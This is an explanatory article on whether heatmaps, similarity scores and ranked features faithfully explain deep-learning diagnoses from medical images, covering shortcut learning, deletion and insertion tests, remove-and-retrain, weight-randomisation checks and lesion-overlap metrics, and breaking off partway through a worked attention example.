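# Attention Weights, Similarity Scores and Ranked Features as Explanations of Deep-Learning Diagnoses from Medical Images

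## Diagnostic image classifiers and what their explanations claim to show

A diagnostic image classifier is a neural network that takes a medical image (an X-ray, an MRI scan, a photograph of the skin, a digitised tissue slide) and returns a score for one or more diagnoses. Developers train it on images that already have a diagnosis, adjusting millions of internal numbers until the scores match the labels reasonably well. They don't write the resulting rules themselves and can't simply read them from the numbers, so they often attach an explanation to the output: a heatmap over the image, a row of similar earlier cases, or a list of features ranked by importance. An explanation can look right to a doctor but misrepresent how the network reached its score, and much of the research tries to distinguish explanations that are accurate from those that only look plausible.

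### One X-ray, from pixels to a probability

One example is a chest X-ray of a patient with a suspected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023) adapted a vision transformer to recognise five chest findings, including pneumothorax. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced this network design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*.

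The software shrinks the X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into squares of 16 by 16. These squares are the patches, and there are 14 × 14 = 196 of them. (Shrinking has a price: Wollek and colleagues warn that it may make subtle pneumothoraces undetectable.) A learned linear projection turns the pixel values of each patch into a list of numbers, its embedding, which is 768 numbers long in the base-size model. The network adds a position embedding to each one, because the patches otherwise carry no record of where they came from. It also puts one extra embedding, the classification token, at the front of the sequence. The input to the first layer is then

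z₀ = [x(class); x₁E; x₂E; … ; x₁₉₆E] + E(pos)

where xᵢ is the pixels of patch i, E is the learned projection and E(pos) holds the positions.

The embeddings then pass through twelve layers. In each, an attention step mixes content between patches, and a small network processes every embedding separately. After a few layers, the embedding that began as the top of the right lung also contains information from elsewhere in the image, which matters for any map drawn from it. The classification token has no patch of its own but collects information from all of them, and its final state serves as the embedding of the whole image. A linear layer computes a class score for each diagnosis as a weighted sum of the values in that embedding. A sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), converts each score s into a number between 0 and 1, so a score of 2 becomes 0.88. Wollek and colleagues chose the sigmoid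 over the more common softmax, which forces the probabilities to sum to 1. The sigmoid suits chest X-rays because one patient can have several findings at once.

Newer chest X-ray models are larger but work in much the same way. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) compared six medical image encoders, which take inputs of 224 to 768 pixels a side and produce whole-image embeddings of 512 to 1,536 numbers. Adding a single linear layer was enough to classify pneumothorax well overall.

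The probability that a classifier reports may be unreliable, whatever explanation comes with it. A model is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it assigns a probability p, a fraction p have the disease. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the image encoder of MedCLIP, a model that learned from X-rays and medical text. The classifiers ranked patients fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.839 for pneumothorax (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), but they were overconfident, so a reported probability of 0.88 need not mean that 88 in 100 such patients have the disease.

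### What the clinician may see next to the number

The most common addition is a heatmap, which is the same X-ray with colour laid over it, brightest at the top of the right lung, for example. In an attention heatmap, the colours show attention weights, which are the proportions in which the network mixes the content of image patches. Most people will take the map to mean that the network based its output of 0.88 on the highlighted region and would have answered differently without it. Raw attention weights are the same for all five findings, so a map of them is not specific to pneumothorax, though most people will probably assume it is.

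Another system might display three earlier X-rays, each with its diagnosis and a similarity score such as 0.93, which measures how close two embeddings are. Some systems look up these neighbours after the classifier has finished. A prototype network instead calculates the class score from similarities to learned reference vectors, which the software usually displays as parts of training images. Either display can suggest that the network diagnosed a pneumothorax because the X-ray looks like the images shown. That explanation assumes both that the resemblance determined the diagnosis and that a doctor would recognise it. Close embeddings are only similar lists of numbers, and two X-rays may have them because both were taken on the same machine.

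A ranked feature list needs named features, so it appears mostly where the model works on clinical data or measurements taken from the image, rather than on pixels. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a systematic review (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026), found such lists most prominent in the prediction of outcomes like cancer recurrence. These lists usually come from SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The top feature is the one estimated to have moved the output most, but some readers will conclude, without justification, that it also matters most in the disease.

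Explanations can refer to pixels, cases or measurements, and Pesapane and colleagues argue that no single criterion can evaluate all three kinds.

### Plausible and faithful

Most later work uses the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations as set out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). The paper is about language-processing models, but its terms also apply to image classifiers. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. For an image classifier, this means that a faithful explanation correctly reports what the output depended on. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that many researchers claimed one of these properties but measured the other. Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation* had already sorted research on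 explanations into the same two kinds.

They also considered strict faithfulness a "unicorn", because any explanation simplifies and will be wrong on some inputs, and they asked for faithfulness to be graded by degree instead of judged as present or absent. Six years later, how to measure it is still unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, makes the same distinction and calls faithfulness an open validation problem, since the available tests are all proxies that rest on different assumptions.

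The distinction matters in medical imaging because classifiers can learn shortcuts. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. A diagnostic classifier that uses a shortcut relies on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives the examples of pen marks beside skin lesions, the patient's position in X-rays for COVID-19, and chest drains in images of pneumothorax.

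The chest drain is the textbook case. Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax by putting a tube into the chest, as Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, so images with the diagnosis often show the treatment too. In the data that Li and colleagues used, 77% of the X-rays with the smallest pneumothoraces contained a tube, against 11% of those with no pneumothorax. With a linear classifier on top, most of their encoders caught these small cases when a tube was present, but none did better than guessing when it was absent. A clinic needs a classifier that can find the cases without a tube, because patients with a tube already have a diagnosis.

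Suppose that our patient has a thin rim of air at the top of the right lung and a drain lower down, and that the heatmap highlights the rim of air. If the network used the air, the map is plausible and faithful, and hiding that strip of the image would lower the score of 0.88. If the network used the drain, the same map is plausible but unfaithful, and hiding the air would hardly change the score. The two maps can be identical in every pixel, so a clinician can't tell them apart by looking. A clinician who sees the unfaithful one will believe that the network recognises collapsed lungs, and may rely on it for the next patient, who has no drain. Jacovi and Goldberg, whose example is a judge reading a prediction of reoffending, think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

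If the map instead marks the chest drain, any radiologist will see that this is a poor reason for diagnosing a pneumothorax. But if the network did rely on the drain, the map is faithful, and it is more useful than the plausible map of the rim of air because it exposes the fault. Wollek and colleagues found such maps with both heatmap methods they tried. Their radiologists said afterwards that the maps had helped them see how much the model relied on chest drains.

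A map can also be both implausible and unfaithful, as when it highlights the diaphragm even though hiding the diaphragm does not change the network's output. Nobody will believe such a map, but it might still lead a clinician to reject a correct result, or a developer to spend a week looking for a fault that the network does not have.

### Why a radiologist's agreement does not settle it

Jacovi and Goldberg rule out testing a map's faithfulness by asking a radiologist whether it is right, or by measuring how much of it falls inside an outline the radiologist has drawn. People cannot judge whether an explanation matches a model's workings, because if they understood those workings they would not need the explanation. The outline shows where the patient's disease is, so it stays the same for every network run on the X-ray, including those that use the drain. This second test fails most clearly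 when the network is wrong, since a faithful map of a mistake ought to highlight an area that a radiologist would never mark.

Agreement between heatmaps and lesion outlines still seems to be some evidence of what a network uses. A network trained only on whole-image labels has never been shown an outline, so if its maps repeatedly highlight small lesions, the most likely reason may well be that it uses them. But Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, note that a heatmap can also overlap a lesion because of the structure of the image, the preprocessing or the built-in tendencies of the architecture. In their experiment on breast MRI, most of the methods that draw a map for a particular diagnosis found the lesion in malignant cases. The same methods scored very differently in a perturbation test, which removes the highlighted patches and records how the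 output changes. Poor agreement can mislead too. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, observe that the surroundings of an object sometimes contribute to a prediction, so a map that highlights areas outside the box is not necessarily wrong.

Explanations that help people make better decisions may still not show how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, follow the model when it was right, and score better, even though all the explanations were made up.

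Medical researchers have been slow to take this up. Of the fourteen mammography studies that Pesapane and colleagues reviewed, five judged explanations only by whether they looked sensible. The other nine took measurements, but several of these measured overlap with known lesions, which on Jacovi and Goldberg's argument is still a test of plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

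### Four other ways to draw a heatmap

Researchers usually judge attention maps by comparing them with heatmaps from other methods, four of which appear often.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) was designed for convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image to produce feature maps Aₖ, each recording where a pattern occurs. The method takes the gradient of the score y for one diagnosis, which is how much y would change if each entry of Aₖ changed slightly, and averages it over all positions to get a weight αₖ. The heatmap is ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ), where ReLU sets negative values to zero so that only support for the diagnosis remains. The heatmap is specific to that diagnosis and coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks first used. For vision transformers, researchers use patch embeddings instead of feature maps.

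Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, compares the image x with a baseline x′, typically a black picture. It fades the baseline into the image in small steps, adds up the gradients on the way, and gives pixel i the attribution

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output. The attributions sum exactly to F(x) − F(x′). If our X-ray gets 0.88 and a black image 0.03, the pixels share out 0.85 between them. The first factor has an awkward consequence for chest X-rays: a pixel as dark as the baseline gets zero whatever the network does with it, and the air of a pneumothorax is dark.

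Layer-wise relevance propagation passes a network's output back layer by layer as relevance, keeping the total constant. In the basic rule from *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. For example, a unit with relevance 0.6 whose inputs contributed 3 and −1 passes back 0.9 and −0.3. Pixels can therefore count for or against a diagnosis. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the method to tissue images and colours the two kinds of pixel red and blue.

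Occlusion is the most direct of the four. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, a 2013 paper, describes moving a grey square across the picture and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. In one photograph, covering a dog's face but leaving its ball in view changed the top label from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball". The method requires running the network again for every position of the square. It also uses pictures unlike those the network was trained on, so the square itself may cause part of any drop in probability.

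### Three purposes

How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose. Wollek and colleagues note that a radiologist checking a diagnosis can confirm or reject a finding more easily when its location is given. A map can help with this even if it doesn't reflect how the network reached its diagnosis, because it directs the radiologist to the rim of air, where she can see the pneumothorax herself. But if she uses the map to decide how far to trust the network's score of 0.88, the map must be faithful for that particular image, which a method's good average faithfulness doesn't establish.

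Explanations can also be used to audit a model. Selvaraju and colleagues give the search for failure modes as the main use of explanations while a system is still weaker than people. An auditor looks through hundreds of maps for implausible ones. A map that marks a drain, for example, suggests that the model may be relying on the drain to make its diagnosis. A few misleading maps do little harm, since the auditor can follow up by comparing the model's results on X-rays with and without drains.

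The third purpose is discovery. Selvaraju and colleagues expected that once machines outperformed people, explanations would teach people what the machines had found. In medicine that would mean a new biomarker, a measurable sign of disease that doctors had not known to look for. Models that predict breast cancer years ahead are a natural place to search. In one analysis that Pesapane and colleagues describe, the attributions looked like focal lesions when the cancer was up to about a year away, but reflected general characteristics of the breast when it was more than three years away. That early, there may be no lesion to outline, and filtering explanations by plausibility would discard whatever is new. But an unfamiliar region that predicts the label could also be a shortcut. A perfectly faithful map would mark either one, so telling them apart takes evidence from outside the network, such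 as images from a hospital with different equipment and habits.

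## How to test whether an explanation reflects the model

If a heatmap is faithful, hiding the regions it ranks high should change the network's output more than hiding the regions it ranks low. Most tests of faithfulness check this, but they differ in how many regions they hide at once, what they replace them with, and whether they retrain the network afterwards. Weight randomisation instead replaces the network's learned weights with random values and checks whether the map changes. Comparing a map with a radiologist's outline measures only plausibility.

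### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gave the two most common tests their present form. The deletion test hides the image's patches one by one, starting with the highest-scoring patch in the map, until all are hidden. After each step, it records the network's probability for the diagnosis. A steep early fall means that the map ranked the important patches first, so a small area under the probability curve is good. The insertion test starts from an empty or heavily blurred image and restores the patches in the same order, so a large area is good. On pathology slides, a close relative of the deletion test is called patch flipping.

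Suppose our patient's X-ray consists of only four patches, which contain the rim of air, the chest drain, the heart and the diaphragm. The network gives a probability of 0.90 for pneumothorax. One method produces map A, which ranks the drain first, and another produces map B, which ranks the rim of air first.

| Patches hidden | Map A's order | Map B's order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
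| One | 0.40 (drain) | 0.85 (rim of air) |
| Two | 0.30 (and rim of air) | 0.75 (and diaphragm) |
| Three | 0.20 (and heart) | 0.30 (and drain) |
| Four | 0.10 (and diaphragm) | 0.10 (and heart) |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The mean of the five readings approximates the area under the curve. Map A has the lower mean, so it is more faithful, although most radiologists would prefer map B. The test can detect a plausible but unfaithful map like B because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the X-ray.

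A mean of 0.38 is hard to interpret by itself, because some networks lose confidence as soon as any patch is hidden, which gives every map of such a network a low score. The test therefore needs a control that hides the patches in random order. Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, reported no such control. They applied Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, which combines attention weights with gradients, to four vision transformers on blood cells and breast ultrasound. They concluded that Grad-CAM was consistently better, but their deletion scores don't support this. Grad-CAM won four of the eight comparisons and lost four, including one on blood cells by 0.82 to 0.60 (lower is better). It did better on insertion, where it won six comparisons, tied one and lost one.

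A statistically significant improvement over a control can still be small. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested the Grad-CAM maps of a chest X-ray classifier and got an insertion area of 0.690, against 0.666 for random order. The difference was highly significant, but the maps' order was hardly better than a random one.

Deletion and insertion can also disagree about which method is best. After one step, the network receives an almost complete X-ray in the deletion test but only a single patch on an empty background in the insertion test. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its first and most informative steps stay close to the real image. In that paper's tests on 1,000 everyday photographs, finer maps scored better on deletion and coarser ones on insertion, so a developer who reports only one test can unintentionally favour a method.

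### Occlusion maps as a yardstick

Unlike the deletion test, occlusion restores each patch before hiding the next. In the example above, hiding only the drain lowers the probability by 0.50, and hiding only the rim of air lowers it by 0.05. A developer can use these drops to check a heatmap from another method.

Sadanandan and Behzadan did this with a grid of 16 by 16 patches. They filled each patch in turn with a uniform grey and recorded

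δ = m(original) − m(occluded)

where m is the margin by which the model prefers its answer. That takes 256 extra runs for each X-ray. They then computed the rank correlation between δ and the heatmap, which is 1 if both put the patches in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. (For most of the vision-language models they audited, it was below zero.)

The comparison tests faithfulness because it uses the model's output, but an occlusion map can miss evidence the network uses. If the drain crosses two patches and either half is enough for the network, hiding one half barely changes the output, so both halves get a score near zero. The deletion test handles this case better because patches stay hidden as more are hidden. An occlusion map can also miss a finding much smaller than a patch.

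### The objection that a masked X-ray is not an X-ray

In any of these tests, whatever replaces the removed information may itself cause part of the change in probability, as the grey square may in the occlusion method.

Petsiuk and colleagues warned that an oval region restored on a plain background might look like a balloon to a classifier. For insertion, they therefore used a blurred background, which has no sharp edges. They kept a constant fill for deletion because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. They wanted the fill that would fool the classifier fastest, so part of the drop in its score may well come from the fill itself.

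*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows that a network's accuracy can fall after pixels are removed mainly because it has never seen such pictures. The network classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 0.5% once the researchers had replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value. A new network trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there.

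### Removing and retraining

Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour, and do the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. At each level, train new networks from scratch on the altered training images. Hooker and colleagues trained five, to average out chance differences.
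4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The faster it falls as the level rises, the better the heatmap method.

They also ran the procedure with random rankings and with an edge filter, neither of which depends on the network. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network) are popular methods, but they did no better than random rankings. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy copies of a map, clearly did better.

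ROAR removes the objection about strange images, but it tests a retrained network instead of the original. Suppose a pneumothorax classifier relies on chest drains, and a method marks the drain in every X-ray, as a faithful method should. ROAR hides the drains and trains a new network, which learns to look for the air instead. Accuracy barely drops, so the faithful method scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is different and that redundant evidence can mask a drop until all of it is removed, which is one reason for testing several levels of removal. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of a dataset, more than how well it explains a particular model. That seems right, so ROAR is a poor guide to whether one patient's map is faithful.

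*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test's scores are persistently biased towards blurry maps, which may inflate the results of coarse methods such as Grad-CAM. The same bias affects ROAD, a later test designed to avoid retraining.

### Better ways of hiding a patch

ROAD and similar methods replace the removed pixels with values that could plausibly have appeared in the training images, such as estimates from the surrounding pixels. Researchers can then test the original network without retraining it, which shortens the test from weeks to minutes. It is difficult to make the replacement realistic without restoring the evidence that was removed. If the removed patch covers the middle of a chest drain, for example, estimates from the surrounding pixels may redraw the drain.

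Vision transformers allow a cleaner method called attention masking. A transformer moves content between patches only through attention, so setting the attention to a chosen patch to zero in every layer stops that patch from contributing to the output. This removes the patch without adding a fill that the network could react to. The method doesn't work for convolutional networks, which have no separate patches to leave out. It also doesn't fully answer the objection, because a network trained only on complete images might respond oddly to an incomplete one.

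### Four ways of hiding patches in breast MRI

Poolpol and colleagues' September 2026 breast MRI experiment shows how much the choice matters. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts from a public challenge, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They split the scans by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. Their classifier was a vision transformer that processes a scan slice by slice and then combines the slices.

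The comparison covered seven heatmap methods. Last-layer attention and attention rollout use only attention weights. The first takes them from the final layer, and the second multiplies them through all the layers. Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and GMAR combine attention weights with the gradients for one diagnosis. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM combine the gradients with the patch embeddings, but HiResCAM skips Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients.

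For the deletion test, they hid patches in steps of 5%, in four ways: with extreme black, with extreme white, with the darkest value in the same scan, and with attention masking. The table gives the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) for the methods that draw a map for a particular diagnosis.

| Order of hiding | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
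| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.445 |

With black filling, Grad-CAM scores 0.347 and random order 0.355, and their confidence intervals overlap. A developer who ran only this test would conclude that Grad-CAM's map was worthless. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scores 0.336 and random order 0.512, and the intervals are far apart. Grad-CAM's score is similar in both tests, but random order scores much lower with black filling because black squares destroy the network's confidence wherever they fall. The score averages the three diagnoses equally, so a network whose output no longer depended on the scan would get 0.333, and with black filling every method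 is already close to that.

Poolpol and colleagues attribute the weak separation to replacement with fixed intensities, but their results suggest that extreme intensities are the main problem. Replacement with the darkest value in the scan separated Grad-CAM from random order almost as well as attention masking did.

They also emphasise that the ranking of methods depends on how patches are hidden. The evidence for this is weak for first place, since Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout are never more than 0.010 apart and their intervals overlap heavily. The hiding method matters more lower in the ranking, where HiResCAM scores slightly worse than random order with black filling but clearly better with attention masking. The insertion test, again with attention masking, also put Grad-CAM first, at 0.637 against 0.505 for random order. Gradient attention rollout was narrowly ahead over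 the first 30% of deletion steps.

### Maps for one diagnosis and maps for none

The deletion test tracks the probability of one diagnosis. This puts attention maps at a disadvantage because they are not specific to a diagnosis, so they may highlight patches that the network uses but that do not affect that probability.

To compare the two families fairly, Poolpol and colleagues removed diagnosis-specific information from the gradient methods by averaging each method's maps for all three diagnoses, counting evidence for and against a diagnosis alike. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the score for random order, and gradient attention rollout's worsened from 0.336 to 0.409. Last-layer attention, at 0.407, was then among the best, just behind the averaged version of Grad-SAM at 0.403. GMAR's score hardly changed, which suggests that its maps had contained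 little information about the particular diagnosis to begin with.

So part of Grad-CAM's lead comes from being given the diagnosis to explain. It is hard to say how large that part is, because averaging the maps may damage the method in other ways, and Poolpol and colleagues don't claim that their way of averaging is the best. The result doesn't make attention maps a good explanation of a particular diagnosis.

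The classifier in this experiment was weak. It classified 57% of the test scans correctly and found only 53% of the malignant cases, though it ranked malignant cases fairly well (AUROC 0.81). Poolpol and colleagues reply that an explanation should be faithful to whatever the network learned. That is true by definition, but it does not establish whether the same methods would perform best on a network good enough to use in a clinic. A network with low initial confidence has less confidence to lose, which may bring the curves closer together. The study is better evidence about the tests than about the heatmap methods, because it used one dataset, one architecture and 116 test scans.

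### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a less demanding test than deletion. If a map explains a network, it should change when the network loses what it has learned. They replaced the output layer's weights with random numbers, then randomised each layer below it as well, working down to the input and redrawing the map after each step. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They compared each new map with the original to measure how similar they were.

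Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Such a map may look excellent to a viewer because the edges in a picture tend to belong to the objects in it.

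Integrated gradients gave mixed results. When Adebayo and colleagues ranked pixels from most negative to most positive, the rankings lost their similarity to those of the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. But the bird in the photograph was still visible in the map after they had randomised many layers. The method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so the picture shows through whatever the gradients are.

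*An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification*, a paper from September 2026, shows integrated-gradients maps that highlight the boundaries of cell nuclei. It presents these maps, together with maps from a relative of Grad-CAM, as evidence that the model attends to diagnostically relevant structures. But nuclear boundaries are edges, and an untrained network might produce similar maps. The weight test would be an easy way to check.

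Adebayo and colleagues also randomised the data by shuffling the labels of the training images, then trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. Such a network can't have learned any real relation between image and label, so if its maps look like those of a properly trained network, the maps don't explain that relation. In their tests, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the object in the picture.

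Passing these checks doesn't show that a map is faithful. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes weight randomisation as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. A method that turned the network's weights into meaningless coloured noise would pass it easily. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the check to a new vision transformer, finds that the maps change a great deal, and infers that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, although the change shows only that the maps depend on the weights in some way.

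A method can also pass this check in one setting and fail it in another. Arun, Gaw and colleagues, including Adebayo, repeated the check on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), and this time guided backpropagation passed. A method passed if randomisation changed its map at least as much as the maps of two different patients differ on average. Five of eight methods failed on X-rays for pneumothorax, but only two failed on X-rays for pneumonia. Plain gradients, which had passed in 2018, failed on the pneumothorax X-rays and passed on the pneumonia X-rays. The criterion, the images and the measure of similarity all seem to affect the result.

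A map that depends on the weights may still not follow the model's output on a given image. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered X-rays so that the AUROC of a commercial prototype fell by 8.6% while its maps stayed the same.

### Overlap with a radiologist's outline

Medical papers have often measured something else, namely how well a map matches the lesion. The common metrics are:

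- **Hit rate**, also known as the pointing game: how often the brightest pixel of the map lies inside the outline.
- **Intersection over union (IoU)**: the area that the outline and the highlighted region share, divided by the area that either covers. It requires a threshold to decide which pixels count as highlighted.
- **Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC)**: how well the pixel scores separate lesion from background across all thresholds.
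- **Attribution mass**: the share of the map's total score that falls inside the outline.

These metrics all measure plausibility, because none of them measures how the network's output responds to any change. A map that correctly shows the network relying on a chest drain would score badly, since Arun and colleagues note that much of the drain may lie outside the outline of the pneumothorax.

Two chest X-ray benchmarks, both using convolutional networks, established the approach for this work. Arun and colleagues tested eight heatmap methods on 10,675 X-rays for pneumothorax and 14,863 for pneumonia. For pneumothorax, the methods' AUPRC ranged from 0.024 to 0.224, compared with 0.404 for a network trained to outline the lesion. For pneumonia, it ranged from 0.160 to 0.519, compared with 0.596 for a network trained to draw bounding boxes. Arun and colleagues recommended such networks for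 locating lesions.

XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients and scores whole regions instead of single pixels, produced the maps that agreed best with the radiologists in both cases. But it failed the weight-randomisation check on both datasets, because its maps changed too little when Arun and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random values.

They also trained the same network twice, and most methods gave rather different maps for the two versions. This is inconvenient for a clinic but doesn't show that the maps are unfaithful, since two networks with the same accuracy may rely on different evidence.

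Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, added a human comparison. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding as the reference, and a separate group of radiologists outlined them again. The best of seven heatmap methods, Grad-CAM, was roughly a quarter worse than the second group on IoU and 29.4% worse on hit rate. It did worst on small findings and complicated shapes, as one might expect of a 14-by-14-cell map stretched over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide. Its hit rate on lung lesions was 65.9% lower than the radiologists', but its IoU was higher than theirs on atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung) and consolidation.

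The network was very good at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers (AUROC 0.969), yet the brightest pixel of the map lay on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Saporta and colleagues describe three possible explanations: the network relies on something other than the device and the map shows this correctly, the network uses the device and the map is wrong, or both the network and the map are at fault. They thought it difficult, if not impossible, to determine which is true from overlap alone. A deletion test could help. If hiding the marked region lowers the score and hiding the device does not, the map is probably right and the network is using the wrong evidence.

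The outlines became a public dataset, CheXlocalize, and researchers still use it. Sadanandan and Behzadan took their pixel masks from it in 2026.

### Controls for overlap

Overlap scores need controls even when they are used only to measure plausibility, because a map can score well without any information about the patient. Pneumothoraces tend to occur in similar places, so Arun and colleagues averaged all the outlines in their training and validation data and used the result as a fixed map for every patient. This map got an AUPRC of 0.142 for pneumothorax and 0.465 for pneumonia. Only XRAI scored higher, so a clinician looking for the lesion would have done at least as well with the fixed map as with any of the other seven methods.

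A map from a network with random weights is another useful control. On the pneumonia X-rays, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation matched the boxes no better with the trained network than with the randomised one, and two smoothed methods did worse with the trained network. What the network had learned about pneumonia therefore contributed little to any overlap between those maps and the boxes.

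Sadanandan and Behzadan also compared the share of attention inside the radiologist's box with the share inside three other boxes: the same box shifted, a box far away and a box of random size. This guards against maps that are bright in the middle of every image, or over the lungs generally. For pixel masks they used a shuffled control, which breaks the link between a map and its own patient's mask. In a chest X-ray classifier that they expected to do well, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 37.5%, but it was 25.0% in the shuffled control. Two thirds of the hit rate was therefore due to chance and anatomy, and a paper that reported only the 37.5% would wrongly credit that share to the map.

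They included that classifier as a positive control. Unless at least one model passes an overlap test, we can't rule out a problem with the metric or the outlines. Outlines by a second group of radiologists help estimate the highest score a heatmap could realistically reach. The radiologists in the study by Saporta and colleagues reached an IoU of at most 0.720, for enlarged hearts, so a heatmap with an IoU of 0.6 may be much closer to the practical limit than it sounds.

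## What an attention weight computes, and the dispute over whether it explains

In the breast MRI experiment, attention maps did about as well as the gradient methods only after Poolpol and colleagues had averaged the gradient maps so that they no longer depended on the diagnosis. The way attention weights are calculated accounts for this result and settles part of a dispute that language researchers began in 2019 over whether attention weights explain a prediction at all.

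### From queries and keys to a weight

An attention step multiplies every embedding by three learned matrices, which gives each patch a query, a key and a value vector. To update the classification token, the network compares that token's query q with the key kⱼ of every patch j and then averages the value vectors vⱼ:

rⱼ = q·kⱼ / √d

aⱼ = exp(rⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(rᵢ)

o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

The dot product q·kⱼ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when they point in similar directions. This similarity score is learned, and a high score need not match anything a radiologist would call similar. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive weights aⱼ that sum to 1. A heatmap displays these attention weights, and the network carries forward the average o.

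Scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, for example, have exponentials of about 7, 2 and 1, so the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A patch loses weight whenever another patch's score rises, even if its own content is unchanged. Because the weights must sum to 1, some patches get weight even in an image that contains nothing relevant.

In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) analysed a very simple attention classifier, with a single attention step followed by a linear layer. They wrote about text, but the same algebra applies to patches. If w holds the linear layer's weights for one diagnosis, the class score is

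s = w·o = Σⱼ aⱼ(w·vⱼ)

The number w·vⱼ is the patch's value along the class direction, and the patch's contribution to the score is its attention weight times that number. Suppose that our patient's X-ray has three patches:

| Patch | Attention weight | Value along the class direction | Contribution | Class score if the patch is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rim of air | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
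| Chest drain | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 | −0.29 |
| Normal lung at the chest wall | 0.1 | −3.0 | −0.30 | 0.52 |

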